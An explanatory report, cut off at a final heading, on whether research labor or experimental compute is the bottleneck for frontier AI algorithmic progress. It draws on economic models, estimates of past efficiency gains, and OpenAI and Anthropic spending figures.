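# Researcher Labor or Experimental Compute: What Limits Frontier AI Progress

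## The two inputs, and what it means for one to be the bottleneck

A company that trains large AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, can improve its next model by putting more computation into the training run. It can also find a better architecture, optimizer, dataset or training method, so that the same computation yields a more capable model. This second kind of improvement is called algorithmic progress, and it has been large. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple measure of it, the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, at predicting text. The paper estimates that this time fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

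Finding such improvements takes research labor, which is the thinking, coding and judgment that people or AI systems supply. It also takes experimental compute, the chip time used to test ideas. Economists and AI researchers disagree about which of the two holds progress back, and the disagreement matters more now that AI systems do some of the labor. Automated researchers could greatly speed up progress on the chips that laboratories already have if labor is the constraint, but not if experimental compute is, because they would mostly be waiting for chips.

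### From an idea to a training run

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists removing duplicated text from the web pages that a model trains on among the easy gains that the field has already used up. A laboratory that did not yet know this trick would discover it roughly as follows.

Someone first has to suspect that repeated pages in the training data waste computation, which takes only labor. Someone then writes a filter that finds near-copies, changes the system that feeds data to the model, and builds a way to measure the result. This coding is also labor, apart from the chips that run any AI coding assistant.

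The small test uses experimental compute. The team trains two small models with the same amount of computation, one on the filtered text and one on the original, and compares their errors on text that neither was trained on. Most of this step is computation, but people choose the size of the models, watch for bugs and decide whether a small difference is real or noise.

An effect in a small model can shrink or vanish in a large one, so the team repeats the comparison at several larger sizes and extrapolates the trend. These larger tests use far more chip time than the small ones. They also require the most judgment, since misreading the results can ruin an expensive model. If the filter still helps, it goes into the final run with many other changes. That run uses a large number of chips but needs comparatively little new thought.

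The two inputs can partly substitute for each other. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, point out that more labor can replace some experiments through more careful design and selection. A team can also stop a failing experiment early. Conversely, a team with spare chips can try twenty settings of a parameter instead of debating which is best. But neither input can fully replace the other. Researchers need chips to find out which of their ideas work, and without researchers there would be nothing worth running on the chips, as Tadepalli (2026) notes in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*.

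### Which compute, and which labor

Laboratories use chips for experiments, for the final training of models they release, and for running finished models (inference). Only the chips used for experiments count as experimental compute. To a first approximation, the same chips can do any of these jobs, so the amount available for experiments is partly a company's choice. A company can move chips from serving customers to research, but it loses revenue by doing so. Outsiders know little about how companies make this choice. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how much laboratories spend on inference for research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes compute allocation as one of three things that companies should report.

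Inference complicates the picture because it is also where AI labor comes from. Whitfill and Wu write total research labor as

L = H + A·K_inf / c

where H is human labor, A is the quality of the algorithms, K_inf is the compute available for running models, and c is the compute it takes to run one AI system as good as a human researcher. The fraction is the number of such systems that the laboratory can run. Two things follow from it. Better algorithms add researchers without adding chips, which is the feedback that makes people worry about runaway progress. And a laboratory with automated researchers has to choose, for each chip, between running another researcher and running another experiment.

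Economic models differ in what they mean by "compute". In the formula further down, K is experimental compute. In Tadepalli's model of research automation, "compute" means only the inference compute that runs AI researchers, so, as he says, the model cannot show whether a shortage of experimental compute would stop an explosion.

Labor is just as mixed. Headcount is the easiest part to measure, but doubling it rarely doubles output, because some researchers work on the same ideas. Tadepalli's model and Whitfill and Wu's model both include a penalty for this duplication. Increasing a researcher's speed avoids it. One researcher who thinks ten times as fast can take ten steps in sequence in the time ten colleagues would each take one, but she still has to wait for her experiments to finish.

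Research taste is the skill of choosing which experiments are worth running and interpreting their results. Standard growth models fold it into a single quantity of labor, so that enough weak researchers always equal a strong one. Tadepalli objects that this implies some number of first-year computer science students would together do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. He reasonably finds this implausible. Unlike a larger headcount, better taste also acts much like a larger stock of chips, because a researcher who picks the promising experiment out of ten candidates saves the chip time the other nine would have used.

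This matters when we apply estimates from the rest of the economy to AI research. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note that argues against a hard compute limit, points out that economists' estimates come from changes in the number of workers per unit of capital. These estimates don't measure what happens when workers become smarter or think faster, and AI researchers may well do both.

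### What a bottleneck is

The bottleneck is the input for which a one percent increase would speed up progress most. The comparison uses percentages because one more researcher and one more chip are not comparable amounts. Economists measure the effect of such an increase as an elasticity. The elasticity of progress with respect to labor is the percentage by which progress speeds up when labor grows by one percent and everything else stays the same.

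Cunningham and colleagues suggest that an easy way to estimate these numbers is to ask managers at AI companies how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with twice both. Tadepalli's analysis of Anthropic uses a simple formula from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, in which software progress is proportional to labor to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. Under this formula, the answers would be 1.46 times the progress with twice the researchers, 1.37 times with twice the compute, and 2 times with twice both.

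By the definition above, labor is the bottleneck in this laboratory, but only narrowly, and the laboratory would gain a lot from more of either input. A researcher there could rightly complain about the queue for chips, and a manager about not being able to hire enough good people, but neither complaint shows which input matters more.

A well-run company should look like this. If it had idle chips, it would move money from chips to salaries until the last dollar spent on each bought the same amount of progress. Cunningham and colleagues show that at this point the elasticity of research effort with respect to each input equals that input's share of research spending. If Greenblatt's formula held, such a company would spend 55% of its research budget on labor and 45% on compute. Spending shares are therefore evidence about bottlenecks if the company spends its money well. Otherwise, they reflect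 only what its managers believe about the value of each input.

Data and training compute are also possible bottlenecks, according to Cunningham and colleagues. Either could slow the improvement of models even if research itself went quickly.

### The formula

Elasticities describe small changes. Automated researchers could raise the supply of labor tenfold or a thousandfold, and for that one needs to know how the response changes along the way. Most of the literature uses a formula from production economics, the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) function:

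**Y = (aL^ρ + (1−a)K^ρ)^(1/ρ), with σ = 1/(1−ρ)**

Y is the pace of algorithmic progress, L is research labor and K is experimental compute, each scaled so that today's level is 1. The weight a, between 0 and 1, sets how much labor counts relative to compute. The exponent ρ, which is at most 1, determines how well one input can replace the other. Whitfill and Wu use the formula to calculate research effort, then adjust the result for duplicated work and for ideas becoming harder to find.

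σ, the elasticity of substitution, carries the same information as ρ in a form with a direct meaning. Suppose wages rise by 1% relative to the price of chip time. A laboratory that keeps its costs down will shift toward chips, and σ is the percentage by which its compute per researcher goes up. When σ is above 1 economists call the inputs substitutes, and when it is below 1 they call them complements. At σ = 1, where ρ is 0, the formula as written would divide by zero, but it has a well-behaved limit, the Cobb-Douglas function Y = L^a × K^(1−a). Greenblatt's formula is a Cobb-Douglas function with a = 0.55.

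Suppose a = 0.5, compute stays at 1 and labor rises from 1 to 10. With ρ = −1, the labor term is 0.5 × 1/10 = 0.05 and the compute term is 0.5. Their sum is 0.55, and raising it to the power −1 gives about 1.8, so ten times the researchers yield about 1.8 times the progress. The table gives the same calculation for other values of ρ and for a doubling of labor.

| Relation between the inputs | ρ | σ | Progress with 2x labor | Progress with 10x labor |
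| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perfect substitutes | 1 | infinite | 1.5x | 5.5x |
| Cobb-Douglas | 0 | 1 | 1.41x | 3.2x |
| Mild complements | −0.2 | 0.83 | 1.40x | 2.8x |
| Strong complements | −1 | 0.5 | 1.33x | 1.8x |
| Fixed proportions | −∞ | 0 | 1x | 1x |

In the bottom row, each researcher needs a fixed amount of compute and cannot work with less or make use of more. Adding labor or compute therefore helps only if both increase, so both inputs are scarce in the strictest sense.

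In every other row, a 1% increase in labor from today's level raises progress by 0.5%, and so does a 1% increase in compute. The value of σ therefore determines how quickly the bottleneck shifts when only one input grows, not which input is the bottleneck today. After the tenfold increase in labor, with ρ = −1, another 1% of labor adds only 0.09%, while 1% more compute adds 0.91%. A laboratory that began with no significant bottleneck is now severely limited by compute. Under Cobb-Douglas, both figures stay at 0.5% however much labor the laboratory adds. For any ρ below 0, progress also has an upper limit that more labor cannot raise while compute stays fixed.

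The column for doubled labor shows why σ is hard to estimate. The values range only from 1.5 for perfect substitutes to 1.33 for strong complements, and the Cobb-Douglas and mild-complement cases differ by about one percent. No manager could answer the survey question that precisely. Forethought makes a related complaint about estimates from other industries, which often rest on roughly twofold changes in the ratio of labor to capital. Using them to predict what happens when labor grows by several orders of magnitude assumes the CES formula holds far outside the range where anyone has tested it.

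### Chip time or experiments

Another difficulty with K is that researchers want chips to run experiments, and the number of experiments per chip is not constant. Forethought argues that when algorithms become twice as efficient, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments on the same hardware at a given level of model capability. The supposedly fixed input then grows along with labor, which makes the case for a bottleneck much weaker.

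The obvious reply is that what counts is experiments close in size to the largest training runs. Whitfill and Wu write the number of these near-frontier experiments as

E = x · K_res / K_tra

where K_res is research compute, K_tra is the compute of the frontier training run, and x measures how far the laboratory can extrapolate from smaller tests. If research compute equals training compute and nobody can extrapolate, the laboratory gets one experiment. If tests at a thousandth of frontier scale are reliable, it gets a thousand. Better algorithms do not help with this count, because they make the frontier model and the experiments more powerful in the same proportion. Larger training runs reduce it.

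Forethought answers that if near-frontier experiments were the limit, algorithmic progress should have slowed over the past ten years, and it did not. Training runs grew much faster than the world's stock of AI chips over that period, so the number of such experiments the world could run fell. This is evidence against a strict limit but weaker evidence against a mild one, since laboratories hired quickly in the later part of the period and the extra people may have made up for some of the lost experiments. Laboratories may also have learned to extrapolate from smaller tests, in which case x rose while the ratio fell.

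### Next month and next decade

A claim about a bottleneck needs to specify a time span. Over the next month, a laboratory's chips, staff and software are mostly fixed. If a thousand capable researchers arrived on Monday, most would find the chips already booked and the tools built for a smaller team, so labor and compute would look like strong complements.

With more time, the laboratory can buy more of the scarce input and change how it works. Forethought cites the economist Charles Jones's hypothesis that firms get stuck in the short run when one input suddenly becomes plentiful, but later invent methods that make good use of it. This would explain why long-run estimates of ρ tend to be higher than short-run ones. Forethought adds that fast-thinking AI researchers might reorganize their work within days or weeks, but this is a guess, and an optimistic one if the new methods need testing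 on scarce chips.

Whether compute is the bottleneck can depend on the time span. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed internal data at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 and saw no evidence that algorithms, compute or data would seriously hold back progress over the next 12 months, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR had little confidence in this conclusion because its understanding of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the review. Readers cannot check the conclusion themselves, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for its highest-level conclusions, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Even if the conclusion is right, compute could still become the constraint in the third or fifth year.

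As researchers use up the easy improvements, each new one takes more experiments to find, and as frontier models grow, each experiment near their size takes more chips. A laboratory with a fixed stock of chips could therefore slow down even if it adapted its methods very well.

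## Where the efficiency gains of 2012 to 2023 came from

Past efficiency gains are one kind of evidence about what limits AI progress. If they came from a long series of separate ideas, progress was probably limited by the supply of ideas and of people to have them. If they came from a few ideas whose benefits increased as training runs grew, compute was more important. Much of the debate relies on a single estimate, from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), that algorithmic progress between 2014 and 2023 improved language models about as much as 22,000 times more training compute would have.

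### The 22,000-fold estimate

Ho and colleagues gathered test results for more than 400 language models, of which 231 came with enough information to use. Each result gives a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a standard text, such as a set of Wikipedia articles. For each model they also noted the number of parameters N (the adjustable numbers inside the network), the number of tokens of training text D, and the publication date Y. They then fitted an equation, which in simplified form is

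**L = (A / N^α) · e^(−a(Y − Y₀)) + (B / D^β) · e^(−b(Y − Y₀))**

The two fractions describe how the loss L falls as models and datasets grow. The two exponential factors represent algorithmic progress and shrink each fraction by a fixed percentage for every year after the reference year Y₀. The fitted values imply that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

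Ho and colleagues got the factor of 22,000 by extending a slightly faster trend, a halving every 7.8 months, from 2014 to 2023. Small changes in the rate make a large difference over nine years. Halving every 8.4 months would give about 7,400, and the two ends of the confidence interval would give about 190 and about 17 million. They call the extrapolation naive and point out that they never observe a gain this large in their data.

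In Ho and colleagues' equation, a year of progress multiplies the effective size of every model by the same factor, whatever its size, so the equation cannot represent a method that helps large models more than small ones. To allow for this, they also fitted versions in which the exponents α and β changed over time. Those versions predicted the data almost as well as the one they chose. They could not tell from the data whether new methods had helped large models more, partly because new methods and larger training runs tended to arrive together.

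The equation also assumes that all laboratories are equally good at any given date. Anson Ho, the paper's first author, calls this clearly false in a later essay for Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI. He credits the criticism to Parker Whitfill and accepts that the true growth rate might be up to nine times slower than the paper's. In the estimates he collected from the literature, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 1.1 to 300 a year. His own best guess, which includes improvements made after the main training run, is a factor of 10 a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50, and he says it might change from one day to the next.

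### Adding up the known innovations

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to rebuild the total efficiency gain from its parts instead of fitting a trend. They start with the LSTM (long short-term memory network), a leading design for language models before 2017. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and updates a fixed-size memory after each. The Transformer, which replaced it, lets every token draw directly on all the earlier ones through a mechanism called attention. It can also process all the tokens of a training passage at once, which suits modern chips.

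Gundlach and colleagues began with ablations, experiments that remove or replace one component at a time. They took a modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, swapped a component for an older version, retrained the model, and measured how many times as much compute it needed to reach the same loss. This ratio is the component's compute multiplier. The normalization step keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range. Placing it before the attention calculation instead of after gave a multiplier of 1.87x, while simplifying it gave only 1.09x. Using the AdamW optimizer instead of the older plain gradient descent gave 1.67x. Rotary encoding, which represents each token's position, gave 1.44x, and a newer activation function gave 1.17x. The choice among common schedules for lowering the learning rate made less than 5% difference.

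These multipliers cannot simply be multiplied together. When Gundlach and colleagues reverted four components at once to approximate an early Transformer, efficiency fell by a factor of only 1.33, compared with the 3.55 expected from the separate results. A modern component may work badly among old ones, or an old one among modern ones, so testing each alone exaggerates its importance. All the changes together, including the switch from LSTM to Transformer, improved efficiency by 7.9x at this small scale.

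Some innovations are hard to test in such small models, so Gundlach and colleagues took estimates from other papers. By these estimates, mixture-of-experts models improved efficiency by about 2x. These models divide part of the network into many "experts" and use only a few for each token, so they can have more parameters without needing more computation per token. Better datasets improved efficiency by at most 3x, and better tokenizers, which cut text into tokens, by about 1.6x. Together, the three gains multiply to just under 10x. Multiplying this by the gains from the ablations gives about 76x, which leaves a factor of 290 between the known innovations and the total gain of 22,000x.

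### How one invention can look like steady progress

Gundlach and colleagues then tested whether the size of a gain depends on the size of the training run. They trained a series of Transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and a series of LSTMs with 1.6 million to 20.5 million, and tuned the learning rate separately for each design. From each loss they subtracted 1.9, their estimate of the part that no model can remove because text is partly unpredictable. The remainder falls as a power of training compute C:

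**loss above the minimum = k · C^(−α)**

The exponent α was 0.067 for the LSTM, 0.089 for the early-style Transformer, and 0.093 for the modern Transformer, so the later refinements to the Transformer barely changed α.

The difference between 0.093 and 0.067 looks small, but it compounds. To match a Transformer trained with compute C, an LSTM needs an amount C_L that satisfies

**k_L · C_L^(−0.067) = k_T · C^(−0.093)**

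Solving for C_L gives a constant times C^1.39. The Transformer's compute multiplier is C_L divided by C, which is a constant times C^0.39, so it grows by a factor of about 2.4 with every tenfold increase in training compute.

Gundlach and colleagues use an estimate that the training compute of notable models grew 4.1-fold a year. Since 4.1^0.39 is about 1.73, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows by 73% a year. Between 2017 and 2023, compute grows by a factor of about 4,750 and the advantage by a factor of 27. If nobody has had a new idea since 2017, the efficiency of each year's models still doubles roughly every 15 months when measured against an LSTM, but does not improve at all when measured against a 2017 Transformer. Gundlach and colleagues report gains of about 63% a year against the LSTM and zero against an ordinary Transformer in a similar comparison.

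The progress looks steady in this example because budgets grew steadily. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes (2026) argues that this mainly explains Ho and colleagues' result, and he calls their trend mostly an artifact of the method. He thinks improvements to the core learning algorithm have raised efficiency less than 10x since 2018, or about 30% a year, not counting the Transformer and one correction to how laboratories size their models. Byrnes is an AI safety researcher who says he has never trained a language model, and he raised his estimate after readers pointed out tricks he had missed.

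### Kaplan, Chinchilla and the total

The correction that Byrnes sets apart concerns how to divide training compute between model size and text. Training compute is roughly 6 · N · D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, so a laboratory with more compute can train a bigger model, use more text, or do both. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended putting most of the increase into size, with ten times the compute going to 5.4 times the parameters and 1.9 times the text. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that the two should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each for the same tenfold increase, and trained a model called Chinchilla to demonstrate it.

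The two rules' recommendations differ more as compute budgets grow. After a 10,000-fold increase in compute, a laboratory following Kaplan's rule would use about 830 times as many parameters and 12 times as much text, while one following Chinchilla's would use 100 times as much of both. Switching to Chinchilla's rule saves little compute in the range that Kaplan tested and more in larger runs. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that it reduces the compute needed for a typical large training run of 2023 by a factor of 3.7. Their calculation assumes that developers followed Kaplan's rule before 2022, and for many models nobody outside the companies knows whether they did.

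For that 2023 run, which takes about 10^22 FLOP (floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps), Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate a 352x gain from replacing LSTMs with Transformers sized by Kaplan's rule. Multiplying by 3.7 for Chinchilla and by 2.6 for everything that does not depend on scale gives about 3,360x. That figure comes from a later revision of the paper; the abstract they presented at ICML 2026, a major machine-learning conference, gives 6,930x. In both versions, the two scale-dependent innovations, Transformers and Chinchilla, account for close to 90% of the gain on a logarithmic scale, where each doubling counts equally.

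The figures of 3,360, 6,930 and 22,000 are all imprecise, so the differences between them matter less than they seem to. When Gundlach and colleagues make the gap between the two exponents 25% narrower or wider, the total ranges from 485x to 35,860x, even with the curves fixed to a loss they measured. Their largest LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP, so the extrapolation covers five orders of magnitude. Researchers also largely stopped working on LSTMs before anyone had found the best way to scale them, and a better-tuned LSTM might close some of the gap. The Transformer's steeper slope is easier to believe, since an earlier study of speech models also found that Transformers scale better than LSTMs.

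Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) estimates how much efficiency would have improved if training runs had stopped growing. It uses an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' numbers, in which efficiency rises 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025. With every run held at 10^18 FLOP, the gain shrinks to 155-fold, and the doubling time lengthens from about 7 months to about 13. Almost all of the 155-fold gain comes from the switch to Transformers.

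### Sorting innovations by whether they need scale

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) had already proposed dividing innovations into compute-dependent ones, which help little or even hurt in small runs but help a lot in large ones, and compute-independent ones, which help about equally at every scale. The paper sorted seven well-known innovations this way and estimated each one's compute multiplier from published results.

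| Innovation | What it does | Compute multiplier | Compute-dependent? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transformer | Replaces step-by-step reading with attention | 20–50x | Yes |
| Mixture of experts | Uses only part of the network for each token | 7–11x | Yes |
| Sparse attention | Lets each token draw on only some earlier tokens | 4.8–7x | Yes |
| Multi-query attention | Saves memory when the finished model runs | 1x | Yes |
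| Rotary encoding | Represents the distance between tokens | 1.7x | No |
| Layer normalization | Keeps values inside the network stable | 1.67x | No |
| FlashAttention | Rearranges the attention calculation to suit the chip | 1x, but 2–4x faster | No |

Most of the large multipliers come from compute-dependent innovations, which agrees with Gundlach and colleagues. However, sorting the innovations takes some judgment. Sanderson and colleagues classify multi-query attention as compute-dependent mainly because its memory savings matter more in large models, although it doesn't improve training efficiency. Their upper figure for mixture-of-experts comes from comparing the chip hours used to train two complete models that differ in many other ways.

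Sanderson and colleagues also ran tests on nanoGPT, a simple public version of GPT-2, at about 50 million and 110 million parameters. In the smaller model, rotary encoding and layer normalization gave multipliers of 1.87x and 1.84x. Multi-query attention and sparse attention made training less efficient, with multipliers of 0.67x and 0.52x. In the larger model, the last two multipliers rose to 0.93x and 0.96x, which they interpreted as the start of a benefit that grows with scale.

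This evidence is thin because the two models differ in size by a factor of only about two, and neither compute-dependent method beat the baseline on the reported multiplier. The figures also seem inconsistent. Both methods had a lower loss than the baseline in the larger model, which by the paper's definition should put their multipliers at 1 or above. The supposedly compute-independent improvements (rotary encoding, layer normalization and FlashAttention) together gave a 3.5x gain in the smaller model but only 1.8x in the larger one. If that decline continued with scale, small improvements would contribute even less to frontier models than their usual multipliers suggest.

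### Paying off at scale and being found at scale

Gundlach and colleagues argue that limits on compute scaling may substantially slow algorithmic progress. Their experiments are about training compute, so they don't show that experimental compute was the bottleneck. Researchers could easily discover an innovation in small training runs even if its full benefits appear only in enormous ones.

The Transformer seems to be such a case. According to figures collected by Sanderson and colleagues, the basic version of the original Transformer used 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP to train for English-to-French translation. The best earlier system used 7.7 × 10^19, over twenty times as much. The Transformer's inventors therefore didn't need an unusually large run to see that it worked. Even its steeper slope is visible in small models, since Gundlach and colleagues ran their final experiments in three days on eight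 chips of an older type. But they knew in hindsight which two designs to compare. Before 2017, researchers also used chips to test alternatives that failed, and nobody has counted these.

Chinchilla is a better example of an idea that needed large experiments. Forethought estimates that the two sizing rules are about equally efficient around 10^20 FLOP, so labs working below that scale had little reason to look for a mistake. Byrnes suggests that researchers found the error soon after it began to matter, and that finding it was expensive because it required training many large models with different ratios of model size to training text.

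Even so, more careful work might have caught part of the error sooner. Later studies traced Kaplan's result partly to the small size of his models, but also to two mistakes of method. He left some parameters out of the count, and he used the same warm-up period, in which the learning rate rises from zero, for every run. A researcher with the same chips could have avoided both mistakes.

Gundlach and colleagues also argue that an innovation whose advantage grows with scale may look modest or even harmful in a small test, so researchers may drop it before anyone tries it at a scale where it would work well. A few architectures from before 2023 aren't enough to show how often small tests are misleading in this way, and any history of successful innovations leaves out the ones that researchers wrongly dropped.

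Forethought adds that larger experiments make good ideas easier to recognize. If the Transformer had not been invented until 2026, even a badly built one would beat an LSTM by perhaps 100x, compared with 1,000x for a good one, and the advantage would still be obvious. In a small experiment, a similar flaw could hide the advantage completely. More compute per experiment would therefore partly make up for weaker research taste. Chips could plausibly speed up discovery this way, but the argument also implies that better researchers could find the same ideas earlier with fewer chips.

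Byrnes thinks the history of language models mildly supports the view that researchers quickly get close to the best efficiency possible for a given approach, data and hardware, and that thousands more person-years of work would improve it little. If he is right, neither more researchers nor more experiments would have added much between the rare large inventions.

### Better data as a rival explanation

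"Algorithmic progress" in these estimates is the improvement that remains after accounting for compute. Beren Millidge argues in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* that the name is misleading because much of this improvement comes from better training data. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell with their method whether a model needed less text because its algorithm used text better or because the text was better.

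Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, and a co-author tested the idea directly in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026). They chose one published model recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models using combinations of the two, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10^19 FLOP, switching from the 2019 data to the 2025 data was equivalent to a 12.0x increase in compute, while the same switch in recipes was equivalent to a 3.7x increase.

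Multiplied together, these gains would come to about 44x. But Patel and Han measured the joint improvement at 1.57x a year, or only about 15x over the six years. As in the ablations by Gundlach and colleagues, combining the separate gains overstates the total.

The experiment is more consistent with scale-dependent efficiency gains than its title suggests. It starts in 2019, after the switch to Transformers, so it leaves out the largest architectural gain, and its small scale gave others little chance to appear. Patel and Han suspect that much of the value of newer recipes comes from making huge runs possible, for example by keeping training stable. They also expect careful data filtering to matter less for large models, which have enough capacity to learn from mediocre text as well as good text. Forethought cites a study that found filtering becomes counterproductive with enough compute.

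Data quality is a weak explanation for most of the 22,000-fold efficiency gain and a stronger one for progress since 2023. Byrnes thinks better data mainly improves benchmark scores and practical usefulness, but Ho and colleagues measured loss on fixed standard texts. Also, most of the older public web collections that Gundlach and colleagues reviewed are within a factor of 3 of one another in efficiency.

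Nanochat, a small public model, matches GPT-2 at about one six-hundredth of the original training cost. Byrnes roughly attributes 6x of that reduction to cheaper hardware, 5x to learning algorithms, 2.5x to fitting the software to the chips, and 8x to better data. He makes clear that these are guesses that multiply to the right total, but they show how data could be the largest single factor without accounting for most of the gain.

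If data was the main driver, the implications for whether labor or compute is the bottleneck are mixed. Finding better ways to filter text takes researchers and many experiments, and small ones seem to be informative. Patel and Han report Ryan Greenblatt's remark that automated researchers could make much of this kind of progress by trial and error. Buying material from human experts takes money, but few chips or AI researchers.

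Synthetic data complicates this further, because a large model often produces the text that trains a small one. Some apparent progress in data is therefore compute used earlier on another model. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher model's performance with about 3% of the training compute. That is a gain of more than thirtyfold only if one ignores the compute used to train the teacher.

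### Mixture-of-experts and post-training

Mixture-of-experts models may be a third innovation whose gains are large and depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues treat the gain from these models as a constant 2x. Forethought cites one study that estimates 7x at 10^22 FLOP and another that estimates 20x at 10^20 FLOP. Both studies find that the gain grows with compute, but they disagree badly about its size, since the larger estimate is for the smaller scale. If either is roughly right, the total reconstructed gain is larger than Gundlach and colleagues found, and more of it depends on scale. Gundlach and colleagues reply in their revision that better ways of scaling the number of experts mostly came after 2023, outside the period they studied.

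Post-training is a much bigger omission. All the figures from Ho and colleagues and from Gundlach and colleagues concern pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. They leave out the later stages that make the model a useful assistant, such as training on human preferences, and training to reason at length before answering, with rewards for answers that a program can check. Gundlach and colleagues cite a separate estimate that the gains from the first reasoning models were equivalent to ten times more pretraining compute, although these models cost more to run.

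Nobody has measured how such gains change with scale. Forethought thinks that reasoning training probably depends on scale, because a model has to solve some problems by luck or skill before it can learn anything from rewards, and small models solve too few. Ho similarly argues in his Epoch AI essay that researchers could have thought of training on human preferences or of reasoning training while working with models the size of GPT-2, and in part they did, but they needed much larger models to see whether the ideas were any good.

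Ho also notes that over the year before his essay, models became more capable without much growth in training compute. Scale-dependence explains this poorly, and he thinks better data is the more likely cause.

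## What laboratory budgets and headcounts show

A laboratory divides its money between people and chips, and its managers know better than outsiders what more of each would achieve. If managers choose well, their budgets provide information about the bottleneck that the history of invention does not. Cunningham and colleagues list the split of research spending among people, data, experimental compute and inference as one of the biggest gaps in the data on AI research. The publicly available figures mainly cover OpenAI in 2024 and Anthropic in 2025 and 2026.

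### OpenAI's spending in 2024

The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI spent about $700 million on salaries, $1 billion on research compute and $3 billion on training compute in 2024.

Estimates based on the models themselves are far lower. In Epoch AI's database of notable AI models, the estimates of training computation for OpenAI's 2023 and 2024 models add up to about 4 × 10^25 FLOP. If research took a third as much computation as training, as The Information's figures imply, it would come to about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. Renting chips for that would cost about $30 million, less than a thirtieth of the reported $1 billion.

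The two numbers measure different things. The database covers the training of models that outsiders know about, so it leaves out failed runs, abandoned models and most early trials, all of which OpenAI had to pay for. OpenAI probably also counts a good deal of experimentation as training in its accounts. With $3 billion it could have trained about fifty models the size of GPT-4, its 2023 flagship, and it released far fewer. OpenAI also spread some of its research costs over several years, on a schedule it has not published, so the $1 billion is not exactly the cost of one year's experiments.

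These figures are also getting old. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites media reports that OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025, and testimony from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, that it would spend $50 billion in 2026. Unless the salary bill rose as quickly, labor is now a smaller share of the budget than it was in 2024.

### Anthropic's accounts

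In October 2026 Anthropic applied to sell shares to the public and disclosed its finances in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Compute is the company's largest expense, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. It spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier.

Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* breaks down the 2026 figure. Serving paying customers cost $2.38 billion, and free access to Claude, Anthropic's AI model, cost at most an estimated $640 million. That leaves at least $5.93 billion, or about two-thirds of the total, for training, research and internal use of Claude. A year earlier, the remainder was about $1.2 billion, or half.

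The remainder covers several different uses. Anthropic runs its chips as a single pool and does not disclose how it divides them among training, research and serving. When Claude writes code for a researcher, the chips it runs on supply research labor, but the accounts record them as compute.

The other figures give a rough ceiling on staff costs. Anthropic had $16.29 billion in revenue and an operating loss of $693 million, so its operating costs were about $17 billion. Subtracting compute, and about $3.1 billion for marketing and fees to companies that resell Claude, leaves about $4.9 billion. If the marketing figure includes the cost of free access to Claude, that cost has been subtracted twice, and the remainder is $5.6 billion. The remainder covers all staff, as well as offices, lawyers and purchased data. Even if all of it went to researchers, their pay would be less than half of what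 Anthropic spends on research and training.

Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* puts Anthropic's revenue per employee at $6.6 million over the latest twelve months. Total revenue in that period was about $35 billion, which implies roughly 5,300 employees. The same calculation gives at least 1,800 for the previous year, so headcount grew less than threefold.

Compute spending grew faster. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure rose from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. At that quarter's rate, Anthropic spends about $7.5 million a year on compute per employee, much of it to serve customers.

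More compute per employee does not by itself show that compute was the scarcer input, since compute spending can rise because labor has become more plentiful. Tadepalli points out that when AI assistance makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas to test, which gives the laboratory a strong incentive to expand research compute in proportion.

In September 2026 Anthropic also published figures on its compute use in a sample week in July. Safety work used about 6% of the compute for AI research and development, and 12% of the compute for research that AI agents led. The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic’s work on next-generation AI* adds that the company counted compute that served safety and capabilities equally as capabilities work, so both figures are conservative.

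This breakdown is by purpose, so it does not separate experiments from final training runs, but it does show that the mix of inputs depends on the kind of research. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) reports Anthropic's caution that safety research usually needs less compute than training very large models. A single exponent for a whole laboratory averages over projects that need very different amounts of compute per person.

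### From spending shares to exponents

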